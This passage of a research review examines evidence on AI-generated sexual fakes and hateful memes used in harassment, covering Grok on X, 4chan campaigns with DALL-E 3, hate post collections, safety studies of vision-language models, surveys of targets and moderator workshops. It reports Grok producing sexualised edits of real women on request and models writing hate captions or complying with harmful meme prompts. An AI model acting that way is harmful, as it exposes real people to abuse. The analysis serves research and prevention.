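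The results are much less reliable on how well known the targets were. The model labelled 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals, and the rest as politicians, adult performers and others. When the researchers checked 200 of these labels, only 52% were right. The model couldn't search the web, and photos often don't show whether a woman has an audience. The two people who checked the labels also often disagreed before they settled on an answer.

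Fontana and colleagues call their estimate for private individuals conservative, since some people in the other categories may be private. But the model may also have labelled little-known content creators as private. Without a breakdown of the errors in each direction, the true share could be well above or below 22.7%. Private people were certainly among the targets, but the figure is too uncertain to compare with the 56% on the 4chan board.

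### Why the two figures cannot be subtracted

The two studies measured different things, so comparing them does not establish that the restrictions cut abuse from 65% to 3%.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January, before the restrictions | 19 February to 27 March, after them |
| Total | 4.6 million images, of which 20,000 sampled | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image |
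| What counted | Any photorealistic person in a sexual situation or revealing clothes | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok met |
| Request examined | No | Yes |

Suppose that 65 of every 100 images in early January were sexualised, of which 30 showed invented people, 20 came from photos that were already revealing, and 15 were new sexual edits of real people. The stricter definition counts only the last group, so the share in January would have been about 15%, and the fall to 3% would be much smaller than it looked. With other equally plausible numbers, the share could have been 5% or 40%. Nobody can work out the right figure from the published sample, because the researchers did not have the prompts.

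A percentage also does not measure the total amount of abuse. If requiring a subscription had cut Grok's image-making by 90% and left the mix of requests unchanged, the amount of abuse would have fallen by 90% but the percentage would have stayed the same. The Delft sample cannot provide that total because the researchers do not know what fraction of Grok's conversations they captured. They say they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed level.

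The restrictions may therefore have greatly reduced the abuse. The second study shows only that they did not end it. X could measure their effect by applying one definition to its own records from before and after 14 January, but it has not published such a comparison.

### When making a picture also publishes it

Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok combined the production, distribution and targeting of sexual fakes into a single act. Previously, an abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photo of the target, generate the picture in private, and then post it somewhere. With Grok, the tool is part of the social network, the photo is often already there, and the finished picture appears as a public reply.

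Each of the old steps took some effort or gave people a chance to stop. Someone who made a fake in private still had to decide to publish it, and some probably never did. On X, someone acting on impulse, out of spite, did not have to make that second decision. The target could also learn of the request immediately from a notification, as Yukari did.

This explains well how Grok lowered the effort involved, but it does not measure harm. The study did not track how many people saw each picture, whether anyone shared it further, or how it affected the targets. A public reply under an obscure post may reach almost nobody. The argument also applies better to a stranger's photo already on X than to a photo of a colleague who does not use the site, because the abuser must still find and attach the colleague's photo.

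Combining image creation and publication should also make the abuse easier to prevent. When a nudify site makes a picture and a social network spreads it, neither company sees the whole process. With Grok on X, the request, the source photo and the generated image all pass through systems run by sister companies. Refusing a request prevents both the creation and the first publication of the image, and the company can see which account made the request.

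### Coordination or imitation

When Yukari complained on X about the fakes, "a flood of copycats" asked Grok for even more explicit ones, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*, a Reuters report reprinted by Nation. She described feeling ashamed of a body that was not even hers, and the experience must have felt to her much like a raid.

A raid, though, usually begins with a call in another community, and no such call is known in Yukari's case. Imitation is enough to explain the attacks, because the thread showed both the request and Grok's answer, giving anyone who read it a target and a working example to copy. The case could still count as a coordinated campaign in a loose sense, because many accounts attacked one woman in response to the same cue. It is not clear how long the attacks lasted.

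The Delft study cannot show how common such pile-ons were. Its 85.9% figure means that most pictures sexualised one person, and it would be the same if every user had chosen a different person. A random sample of conversations also includes only some of the requests in a pile-on. If the researchers sampled one conversation in fifty, a pile-on of 20 requests under one photo would on average contribute less than one conversation to their data.

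A long campaign against one celebrity should still have stood out, but none did. The most frequently named targets, the singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney, each appeared in 28 cases, under 2% of the total. But the researchers recorded names only for public figures, so they would not have noticed several users targeting the same private woman.

Researchers would need every request under a photo, with times and account names, to tell coordination from imitation. If most of the accounts had already been active in one outside group, that would point to a raid. If they had no earlier connection and arrived as the thread gained views, imitation would be more likely. X has this data, except for what people say to each other on other sites.

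### What banning repeat requesters could prevent

The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of the accounts that asked Grok for an image. Of these, 669 had one confirmed case each. The other 170 had two or more and together produced 857 cases, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active accounts produced 309.

Suppose X had banned every account straight after its first confirmed case. Each of the 170 repeat requesters would still have made one picture, so the bans would have prevented

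857 − 170 = 687 cases

and 687 out of 1,526 is 45.0%. The nine most active accounts would account for 300 of the prevented cases. If X had waited for a second confirmed case before banning anyone, it would have prevented 517, or 34%.

The 45% is a maximum for the cases in the sample, because it assumes that X recognises each user's first case instantly and that banned users do not come back under new names. A user who makes ten pictures in an evening would finish before a moderator looked at the first one the next morning. The man who harassed Caitlin Roper of Collective Shout came back under new names at least 22 times. Requiring a paid subscription might discourage this somewhat, since a banned user would have to pay again for each new account.

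The share could be higher than 45% for X as a whole. The researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations, so many accounts with one case in the sample probably had others outside it. X can see every conversation and could have banned those users too. A ban after the first case would still not help the first target, whose picture would already be public.

The calculation also leaves out mistaken bans. Of the 2,643 conversations that Qwen3.5 flagged, the human checker rejected 1,117, or 42%. If X had banned accounts automatically based on a similar program's flags, it would have punished many people who had not made a sexual fake of anyone. Having a person confirm each case would prevent most of those errors, but the most active users could make more pictures in the meantime.

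## Measurements of generated memes and hateful images

People also generate pictures to mock or dehumanise others, or to rally a crowd against them. A well-documented early drive to mass-produce such pictures began on 4chan in October 2023, just after Microsoft made OpenAI's new image model, DALL-E 3, free to all users of its search engine, Bing. Within two days of the release, according to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, 4chan users were recruiting people in a thread to make racist images with the model and post them across the internet.

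### The October 2023 drive

Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes a public call to make propaganda with AI-generated images. "We're making propaganda for fun," the organiser wrote. "Join us, it's comfy." A picture guide showed newcomers how to generate an image, add a caption that made it look like part of a political campaign, and post it on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. A guide to "good vs. bad AI memes" recommended pictures that were funny, provocative and easy to understand. The public call and shared instructions are strong evidence of coordination, but the campaign targeted Jews and immigrants in general rather than any one person.

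The size of the drive is hard to judge. Bellingcat counted 254 posts on /pol/ that linked to the image generator in the first days of October. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later found hundreds of such posts with more than 100,000 replies between them, many containing what looked like an AI image. Neither figure shows how many people took part or how many images they made. Organisers often put the link in the opening post of a new "Memetic Warfare General" thread, so a few regulars could have posted it many times. The images' reach is also unclear. 404 Media saw some on a TikTok account that is now gone, but nobody tracked them across platforms, and /pol/'s "Operation Google" in 2016 had barely reached Twitter.

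DALL-E 3 made some images easier to produce. When Bellingcat gave rival models the same requests, they mostly failed at scenes with several figures doing different things, which DALL-E 3 could handle. It also copied company logos well, and one 4chan user used it to make a realistic poster for a fake Pixar film about the Holocaust. Fortune (2023) noted that users could refine a picture by chatting with Bing.

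GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, considered scale the main novelty, because users could now produce endless variations of one image and overwhelm moderators. This is plausible, since new variations can evade hash matching. But /pol/ users were already posting a huge variety of images in 2016, so the larger gain was probably the ability to make finished-looking pictures to order.

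### What the threads taught and traded

The "Memetic Warfare General" threads continued into 2024. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, describe users comparing image models, sharing guides on how to adapt them and posting finished propaganda. They also analysed 66 AI-generated images from April to July 2024. Of these, 69.7% showed recognisable figures, 28.8% contained racist elements, 28.8% were antisemitic and 9.1% used Nazi imagery.

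These percentages are weak evidence about /pol/ as a whole. The researchers drew the 66 images from a set of 900, and according to the methods section, more than 800 of those came from one X account that reposts 4chan material, though the abstract describes the set as coming from the board. The results therefore largely reflect what the account's owner chose to share. The detector also classified only about 100 of the 900 as AI-generated, surprisingly few given the source, so it probably missed many. The paper is more useful for its description of how users teach one another.

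### Two collections of hateful posts

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. The non-profit, which monitors antisemitism online, found them with keywords and detection software, and its analysts kept only those they judged both antisemitic and AI-generated. A third of the posts portrayed Jews as greedy. About a fifth mocked, denied or justified the Holocaust, and another fifth celebrated or encouraged violence after events such as Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. Some may contain no generated picture, because a significant share used an AI-generated song that celebrates attacks on Tel Aviv.

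The 307 posts received about 30 million views, spread very unevenly. One Instagram account that made fake news broadcasts posted 17 of them and drew 18.6% of the views, or about 330,000 per post, compared with 85,000 for all the others. Who posted a picture seems to have mattered a great deal, as with the memes that Zannettou and colleagues traced before image generators were common.

Removal rates also varied widely. CyberWell published the percentages below, and the counts follow from them.

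| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The overall rate was 63.5%, compared with 52.5% for the antisemitic posts of all kinds that CyberWell tracked in 2025. The group attributes the difference partly to violent posts, which platforms remove more readily, and partly to the mix of platforms. X supplied 37% of the earlier posts but only 8% of these. The other platforms together removed 67.4% of the AI-generated posts, so if X had supplied 37% of them as well, the overall rate would have been

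0.37 × 20% + 0.63 × 67.4% = 49.9%

On this rough comparison, platforms removed AI-generated antisemitism about as often as other antisemitism.

An ordinary user who reports a post might get worse results than CyberWell, which is an official reporting partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Caitlin Roper, for example, had no such status when she reported pictures to X that showed her being murdered. CyberWell asked platforms to remove the song about Tel Aviv. If it also reported many of the other posts, the rates partly measure how platforms treat complaints from a trusted partner.

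Researchers for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) started from accounts instead of keywords. They chose 297 Hindu nationalist accounts with a record of targeting religious minorities, favouring active accounts with many followers and high engagement. On these they found 1,326 AI-generated posts against Muslims from May 2023 to May 2025, in four main categories:

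- conspiracy theories, such as "Rail Jihad", a supposed Muslim plot to sabotage trains
- exclusionary and dehumanising pictures, such as snakes wearing skullcaps
- sexualised pictures of Muslim women
- violence in an appealing style, such as that of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli

Views on X account for 24.1 million of the 27.3 million "engagements" in the headline figure. Likes, comments and shares totalled about 2.8 million, two thirds of them on Instagram. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports that sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, 6.7 million. At least 3.9 million of that must be views, so this category may rank first simply because more of its pictures appeared on X.

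The trend over time is more informative than the totals, because the researchers followed one set of accounts. Those accounts posted few AI-generated images until June 2024 and many more afterwards. Output peaked in September 2024, during the Rail Jihad rumours, and in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were fashionable. Both current events and new tools seem to have increased output.

Of the 187 posts reported to the platforms, only one was gone when the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published its findings, compared with 195 removals in the antisemitism data. This comparison can't show that platforms protect Jews better than Muslims, because the two research groups studied different posts and may have reported them through different channels, and the Indian sample has no posts from TikTok, the platform that removed the most.

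Neither collection can show how common such images are among all posts. CyberWell discarded any post that did not meet its definition, and accounts known for attacking minorities will contain far more hate than typical ones. Measuring prevalence would require a random sample of all posts, similar to the random sample the Center for Countering Digital Hate took of Grok's images.

### When picture and caption are harmless apart

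The antisemitic posts that stayed online mostly relied on coded language, humour or a label such as "#satire". Memes create a further problem for moderators, because a picture and a caption can be harmless separately and hateful together. Consider two pictures, each with two possible captions:

| Picture | "Somebody call pest control" | "Home at last" |
|---|---|---|
| A wasps' nest | Harmless | Harmless |
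| A family in headscarves at an airport | Hateful | Harmless |

A filter that checks only captions cannot distinguish the joke about wasps from the attack on the family, so it must block both or neither. A filter that checks only pictures has the same problem with the two versions of the family photo. *HateSieve* (2024) calls such combinations "confounder memes" and notes that they cause trouble for the safety filters around AI models.

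Programs that process picture and caption together do better, but they have sometimes failed when the meaning depends on cultural background, according to *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025). For example, in the posts that CyberWell collected, some people used a juice-box emoji to dehumanise Jews, and a program not trained to recognise this code has no basis for flagging it.

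### Models that read memes and write them

Vision-language models have more of this background knowledge. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested several on Hateful Memes, a set of more than 10,000 examples that Facebook built around the confounder problem. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, detected hate best. The researchers then used it to turn 490 hateful memes into harmless ones and asked people to judge the results. Newer models probably interpret memes better, although slang and codes also change.

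Harassers can use the same ability to write captions. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed seven open-weight vision-language models 39 hateful memes, 34 well known and five recent. They asked each model 25 questions about every meme, covering what it showed, what it referred to and what emotion it conveyed. Three experts scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.68 to 4.07. Telling a model the meme's name improved its answers, especially for less popular memes.

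The researchers then asked the models to write hate speech, jokes and slogans based on the memes. A Google program that scores text for toxicity flagged about 40% of the hate speech and just over 10% of the jokes and slogans. The second figure may be too low, because the program scored only the text and would miss a joke that becomes hateful next to its picture.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50,430 items in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* and found that the models complied with harmful requests more often when a real meme accompanied them. But people can easily write cruel captions themselves, so a model's help adds little to a campaign unless the harassers want thousands of different captions.

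Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qu et al. that explored how someone could use image models to adapt known hateful memes into attacks on a chosen person or community. The study used models that are now old, but it is one of the few experiments in this area to consider individual targets.

Newer image generators also understand more of the language that people use on forums like 4chan. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion models with five multimodal large language models, which combine language understanding and image generation in one system. They switched off all external safety filters and ran 1,184 prompts, 500 of them from 4chan, ten times each on every model. The diffusion models produced fewer unsafe images, partly because they often failed to understand the request.

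In a follow-up with 50 of the 4chan prompts, one diffusion model produced garbled pictures or plain lettering 80% of the time, so at most about a fifth of its output could have been usable hateful or sexual images. The five newer models each failed this way at most 4.5% of the time. When Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with innocent ones, the diffusion models failed about as often, which suggests that the slang and sentence structure caused the failures rather than the obscenities. A newcomer to a thread like the one in October 2023 would probably now need less coaching on how to word a request, at least with an unfiltered model.

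### Whether generated memes spread further

*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,526 Instagram images about the American presidential election, posted between April and August 2024. About 15% of the memes were AI-generated. Memes received more likes and comments than other images, while AI-generated images received fewer. The combination of meme and AI generation had a positive effect, which the researchers describe as a boost for AI memes.

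That boost does not necessarily mean that AI memes beat ordinary ones. Leaving out the number of followers, which the researchers also took into account, their model has the form

log(likes) = a + b·meme + c·AI + d·(meme × AI)

where "meme" and "AI" are each 1 or 0. An ordinary meme scores a + b and an AI meme scores a + b + c + d, so the difference between them is c + d. The study found that c is negative and d is positive. If c were −0.10 and d were +0.08, for example, AI memes would still get slightly fewer likes than ordinary memes. The positive d shows only that being AI-generated hurts a meme less than it hurts other kinds of picture.

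AI-generated content has a clearer advantage in engagement in studies of misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that misleading posts with AI-generated content received about 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for topic and other differences. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied more than 150,000 posts on X for which users had written correction notes. AI-generated images made up about 16% of the image posts but were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1%, or roughly a quarter of them.

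The popularity of the generated images came mainly from likes, while real pictures with false captions drew more reposts and replies in proportion to their likes. This difference matters for harassment because a like does not send a picture to the target or bring in another attacker. Correction notes are a poor way to find hateful memes, since users write them to dispute facts, and many insults make no factual claim.

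In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), raters judged memes made entirely by AI to be funnier and more creative on average than those made by people, with or without AI help. The differences came mostly from memes about work, though, and the study measured sharing only by what raters said they would share. None of these studies compared generated and handmade memes attacking the same target, so it is still unclear whether generation helps a hateful meme spread.

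### Groups and named people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hatred of groups. The two collections of posts include an image only if it attacks Jews or Muslims as such, and the detection experiments define hate by traits such as race, religion and gender. All of them would usually exclude a cruel picture that mocks one woman's face or job.

About 46 of the 66 /pol/ images showed recognisable figures, but not necessarily to attack them. Some, such as those of Donald Trump holding a rifle and Adolf Hitler in sunglasses, may have been admiring. Only about 10% of the set showed politicians in exaggerated or demeaning ways. One other image mocked a sheriff, Mike Chitwood, over the case of a man who had threatened him. It could have been part of a campaign against him, but a single picture isn't enough to establish that.

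CyberWell documents a more serious case. After the shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, somebody posted a generated picture of a survivor, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiling while a woman painted blood on his face, suggesting that he had faked his injuries. Al Jazeera's report on AI images of Muslim women in India also begins with one person, Samreen Ayoub, a freelance model from Indian-administered Kashmir, who was stunned by a video a friend had found on Instagram. Neither source gives the number of accounts involved, so these cases are weak evidence about coordination.

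People can also use propaganda against a group to target individuals without generating a new image. In July 2025, users turned an old taunt about Jewish entitlement into AI videos and posted them in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks. A researcher who only counted generated images, with or without reposts, would not learn who had received them.

Abuse aimed at one person can be even harder for a program to recognise than the mismatch between picture and caption in a confounder meme. A photo of a front door captioned "lovely garden" reads as a compliment to most people, but as a threat to the woman who lives there. A moderator would have to know whose door it is to recognise the threat, so the woman usually has to explain it.

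## Surveys and interviews with targets, the public and moderators

Surveys can show how harassment affected the people targeted, while counts of posts or images can show only what harassers published. Surveys can also reach people who have closed their accounts or who were abused only in private messages that researchers could not collect. However, they depend on what people know, remember and are willing to tell researchers.

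### Women in public life

In late 2025 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of activists, human rights defenders, journalists and others who speak in public. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 641 women from 119 countries. Of these women, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work, which could mean anything from insults to doxxing and threats. About 41% had experienced offline abuse, such as stalking or assault, that they connected with online violence, and 23.8% said some of the online abuse had involved AI.

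That last figure is based on the 558 women who answered the question about AI, of whom about 133 said yes. Only about 448 women in the survey had reported online violence at work, so at least 110 of those who answered the AI question had not. The 133 are 21% of all the women surveyed. If all 133 had reported online violence at work, they are 30% of the women who had.

UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists sent the survey through their own networks and partner organisations, and relied partly on recipients to pass it on. Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer fifty questions about it, so the 70% is probably higher than the rate among all women in these professions. Posetti and colleagues state that the results are "not generalizable".

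UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), a press release on later results from the same survey, describes the abuse as often "deliberate and coordinated". That may well be right, but neither of the two published reports gives a figure for how many women faced a coordinated attack, or explains how a respondent could have known that an attack was coordinated.

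### What counted as AI

The researchers asked whether any of the abuse had involved AI "to the best of your knowledge". Respondents could answer yes, no or prefer not to say, so a woman who could not tell had to guess or decline. Some probably mistook an ordinary photo edit for AI, while others would not have recognised a chatbot-written insult as AI.

UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* gives deepfakes and manipulated content as examples of AI-assisted violence. But *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second report from the same survey, found that only 6% of the women had been the target of "deepfakes or manipulated images/video", a category that also includes fakes made without AI. That is about 38 women, fewer than a third of the 133. A few more may have reported a synthetic nude as non-consensual sharing of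 personal images, which 12% had experienced. Many of the others among the 133 were probably thinking of bots or generated text.

The 6% is therefore a better guide than the 24% to how many of these women faced fake pictures. The rate ranged from 5% among journalists to 10% among writers and other public communicators, a group that includes influencers. Influencers post many pictures of themselves, which might explain the difference, but the group had only 124 members, so the 10% represents about a dozen women.

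### Silence, illness and complaints to the police

Surveys are most useful for measuring harm that leaves no public trace. In the April 2026 report, 41% of the women said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% did so at work. About 24% said a professional had diagnosed or treated them for anxiety or depression connected with the abuse, and 13% said the same about post-traumatic stress disorder. Among writers and other public communicators, half censored themselves on social media and 39% reported anxiety or depression.

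One journalist and community organiser wrote that she had resigned in December 2023, unable to cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge. An environmental journalist in India described thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages with false accusations of treason. Local activists who had seen such posts confronted relatives of the journalist, who described withdrawing from investigative reporting. Neither account mentions a generated image.

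Posetti and colleagues also did not publish a comparison of women who reported AI-assisted abuse with women who reported only other kinds. The figures therefore show that online abuse often does serious harm, but not that AI makes the harm worse. They may also miss some of the worst cases if women who have left public life are no longer on the mailing lists of journalists' and activists' groups.

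For journalists, the researchers could compare the answers with a similar survey from 2020:

| Women journalists and media workers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced online violence at work | 73% | 75% |
| Linked offline abuse to online violence | 20% | 42% |
| Censored themselves on social media | 30% | 45% |
| Reported online violence to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Took legal action | 8% | 14% |

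All the differences except the one in the first row would be too large to be sampling error if the two samples were random. But neither was, and the researchers invited some people from the 2020 survey to take part again. If those who accepted were mostly women who were still being abused, that alone would raise the later figures. The abuse could also have become more serious while staying about equally common. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations or show how much of any change came from AI.

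A quarter of the women in the 2025 survey had complained to the police, and only 10% of those said that their complaint led to charges. About 27% met reluctance or a refusal to investigate, and 24% felt that officers blamed them, for example by asking what they had said to trigger the abuse. An activist in France compiled a detailed file on a far-right campaign against her, and a government minister also reported the abuse to a prosecutor, but the authorities dismissed her complaint without investigating.

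### The ten-country survey

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest widely cited figure for victims of "deepfake pornography", 2.2%. The figure comes from a survey of the general public, in which YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, describes the 2.2% as people of whom someone had generated intimate images. The survey used a wider definition, which included anyone who reported at least one of three experiences: someone had made a deepfake of them (1.2%), shared one (1.3%) or threatened to share one (1.2%). But it covered only videos, because the researchers first asked about altered images in general, then whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake.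 They would not have counted a woman shown in a still picture from a nudify tool, or someone who was unsure whether a video was a deepfake.

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in public life | Late 2025 | Any online abuse involving AI | 23.8% |
| Women in public life | Late 2025 | Deepfakes or other manipulated images or video | 6% |
| Adults in ten countries | Mid-2023 | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake video of them | 2.2% |
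| Women in ten countries | Mid-2023 | Someone made a sexual deepfake video of them | 0.7% |

Much of the gap between 24% and 2.2% comes from the questions, since the 24% figure covers every use of AI in abuse and the 2.2% figure only sexual videos. The respondents also differed, because journalists and activists have opponents and publicly available photographs, while YouGov chose its respondents to resemble the whole adult population, including people who rarely go online. The tools also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. The ratio of the two figures therefore does not measure how much more danger women in public life face, though these differences do not make either figure wrong.

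Both surveys also miss people who never learn that a fake exists. Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who makes a fake for sexual gratification, or to practise their skills, has no reason to tell the person in it. One Danish respondent found it hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim "without knowing it". The surveys probably miss fewer cases of harassment, because a harasser usually wants the target to see the picture. They may therefore miss most of the private fakes that people request on 4chan but catch most of those that harassers send directly to a target. They could also miss a fake that circulates only among the target's colleagues.

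More men than women said that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although nearly all the targets on deepfake sites are women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that some of the men were victims of sexual extortion, in which the blackmailer may never publish the video. They also note that many of the women on deepfake sites are actors and musicians, who rarely answer opinion polls. Careless answers might also explain the difference, because the experience is so rare that a few hundred people ticking the wrong box could double the result.

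### Teenagers

Surveys of teenagers have produced very different figures. For *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. About 55% said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves, and 36% said someone had made a sexual AI image of them without consent.

These figures are probably far too high for teenagers in general. The polling company showed a consent form and the full list of questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. If none of the other parents' children had been victims, the true rate among all these families would be

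36.3% × 967 / 9,098 = 3.9%

The real figure could be higher, but the calculation shows how much depends on the families who refused. Another 264 people gave an age outside the permitted range, although the company had invited only parents it had listed as having a suitable child. This casts some doubt on who filled in the form. Steel acknowledges that the parents' choices could have biased the sample, but describes it as nationally representative.

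A larger survey, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), gave much lower figures. It polled 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. Only 8% said they had made AI-generated sexual content of any kind. About 44% had seen some, and 11% of those, or about 5% of all the teenagers, had seen content depicting themselves. That is close to the 6% who said they were direct victims in a 2025 survey by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, though some of the 5% may have made the pictures themselves.

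In a survey by Common Sense Media (2026), about 11% of all teenagers had seen AI-generated sexual content depicting themselves or someone they knew. In its press release, the organization said "almost a quarter" of teenagers had, but the survey report gives 24% only for those who had seen any AI-generated sexual content.

Questions about acquaintances also produce much larger numbers than questions about respondents themselves. Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) summarizes its survey of 1,200 young people. One incident can affect the answers of an entire school. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app to make fakes of more than 30 girls, and most of their schoolmates could have answered "yes" afterwards. The question is therefore a reasonable way to find out how many schools have had a case, but a poor way to count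 victims.

Two thirds of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake (71% of girls and 62% of boys). Of those who were worried, 23% (about 15% of all the teenagers) posted pictures of themselves less often, and 9% (about 6% of all the teenagers) had deleted accounts. More of the teenagers had cut back on posting than had seen a fake of themselves. Nudify tools apparently make some young people post less or delete accounts before anyone has attacked them.

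The polling company recruited from panels of people who had signed up for surveys, and teenagers needed a parent's consent to answer. The published margin of error of 2.7 points does not cover the bias this could introduce. Still, the survey is a better guide than Steel's, because its figure for victims is at least close to Thorn's.

### People who admit making fakes

Umbach and colleagues also asked respondents about their own behaviour, in deliberately neutral language. Across the ten countries, 1.0% admitted making a sexual deepfake video of someone without consent, 1.0% admitted threatening to share one, and 0.7% admitted sharing one. In total, 1.8% admitted at least one of these. Among men, 1.5% said they had made one, compared with 0.6% of women.

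People have reasons to hide such behaviour, so the true rate may be higher. It has probably risen since 2023, when making a deepfake video still took some effort. But 1.0% of this sample is only about 170 people, so a few dozen careless or joking answers would change the figure noticeably.

The definition of AI-generated sexual content included invented characters and pictures of people in revealing clothes, and some teenagers had made images of themselves, so the 8% who had made such content are not all abusers. Among those who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. Boys were again more likely than girls to have made it (11% against 4%). Of the teenagers who had seen such content, 82% thought making it without permission should be illegal, but 23% considered it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

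None of these surveys included a question about whether people had made a fake as part of a group attack, and Umbach and colleagues did not ask about motives for making deepfakes. The surveys can show roughly how many people make sexual fakes, but not how many of those people are harassers, or whether the harassers would have harassed the same person by other means.

### What moderators and other experts expect

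People who handle abuse professionally see many more cases than any one target does. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists from industry, academia and civil society in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse and illegal content online. The five workshops, held between March 2024 and January 2025, were on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Only eight to ten people attended each one, so the evidence on harassment comes mainly from a very small group.

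Participants in all five workshops thought that AI let attackers produce more material, faster and with less skill. One harassment specialist called it much cheaper than hiring a "troll farm", a business that runs fake accounts for pay. Another recalled that altering a picture used to require Photoshop, expertise and time. Participants had already seen the targets widen from celebrities to teachers and school students, which fits the measurements of 4chan. A child safety specialist expected a platform to act quickly for Taylor Swift but not for somebody unknown.

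One of the specialists also said that abusers had first experimented with commercial chatbots and were moving to open-source models as the chatbots gained safeguards. This is second-hand evidence, but the specialist had presumably watched the shift happen, whereas the 4chan studies mostly recorded which models people were using at a single point in time.

The specialists hoped that AI could help defenders by reviewing abuse in languages for which platforms have few human moderators. It could also spare moderators some of the worst images. One participant imagined a "comforting mommybot" that would monitor abuse so the target did not have to read it, and guide her through each platform's complaints process. Such a tool might have helped Caitlin Roper of Collective Shout, who did this work every morning.

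Others had reservations. One feared that executives would see software removing the obvious hate speech and dismiss the people who understand coded threats. Another said that easy cases help train new moderators and help a team learn where its limits are, and admitted that they enjoyed banning users.

The researchers asked participants to write an "optimistic story" set two years in the future, in which AI reduced harm in their field, so much of the optimism about defence is speculation written on request. One story ends with platforms joining forces, solving online toxicity and living happily ever after. Participants' accounts of attackers also mix experience with prediction, because they discussed how attackers might use AI and what could change within one or two years. The paper does not report how many people held each view.

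The researchers' employer may also have influenced the discussion. Four of the five work for Google, which develops AI models. They held the workshops in Google offices and gave a talk about the technology before asking participants how their fields might change. Participants still criticised technology companies freely, so any pressure to be polite seems to have been weak.

The election specialists expected AI to have a fairly modest effect, because the internet already held more false and harmful material than anyone could moderate. The harassment specialists were more worried, but Kelley and colleagues summarise their view as being that AI strains "an already failed defense system". If they are right, a woman who reports an AI-generated picture may get no help for the same reasons she would have got none if it had been made by hand.

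## Incident databases and platform transparency reports

Researchers who count fakes usually study one forum or platform, but two public databases try to record harm involving AI wherever it happens. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive, review news reports by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news automatically. Platforms and AI developers also publish how many posts they removed and accounts they banned. None of these sources can yet show how often harassers use generated images, mainly because they count articles, events or removals rather than attacks.

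### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event or adds to one already on file. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or a near miss. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the event qualifies, the editor gives it a number, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and lists the system's developer, its user and the people it harmed.

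Asking what would have happened without AI is similar to asking about uplift, but narrower. A generated nude of a student easily passes this test because the picture would probably not exist without a model. The database editor does not have to ask whether her classmates would have bullied her in some other way.

A coordinated campaign can count as a single incident if the same people attacked the same targets with the same tools and aim. An editor may also give an attack within the campaign its own number, for example if that attack has its own victim and date. But Atherton and McGregor advise against a new record for every post, image or target. Studies that report a pattern without describing individual events do not count as incidents, so the 24,105 fakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan would add nothing to the incident total.

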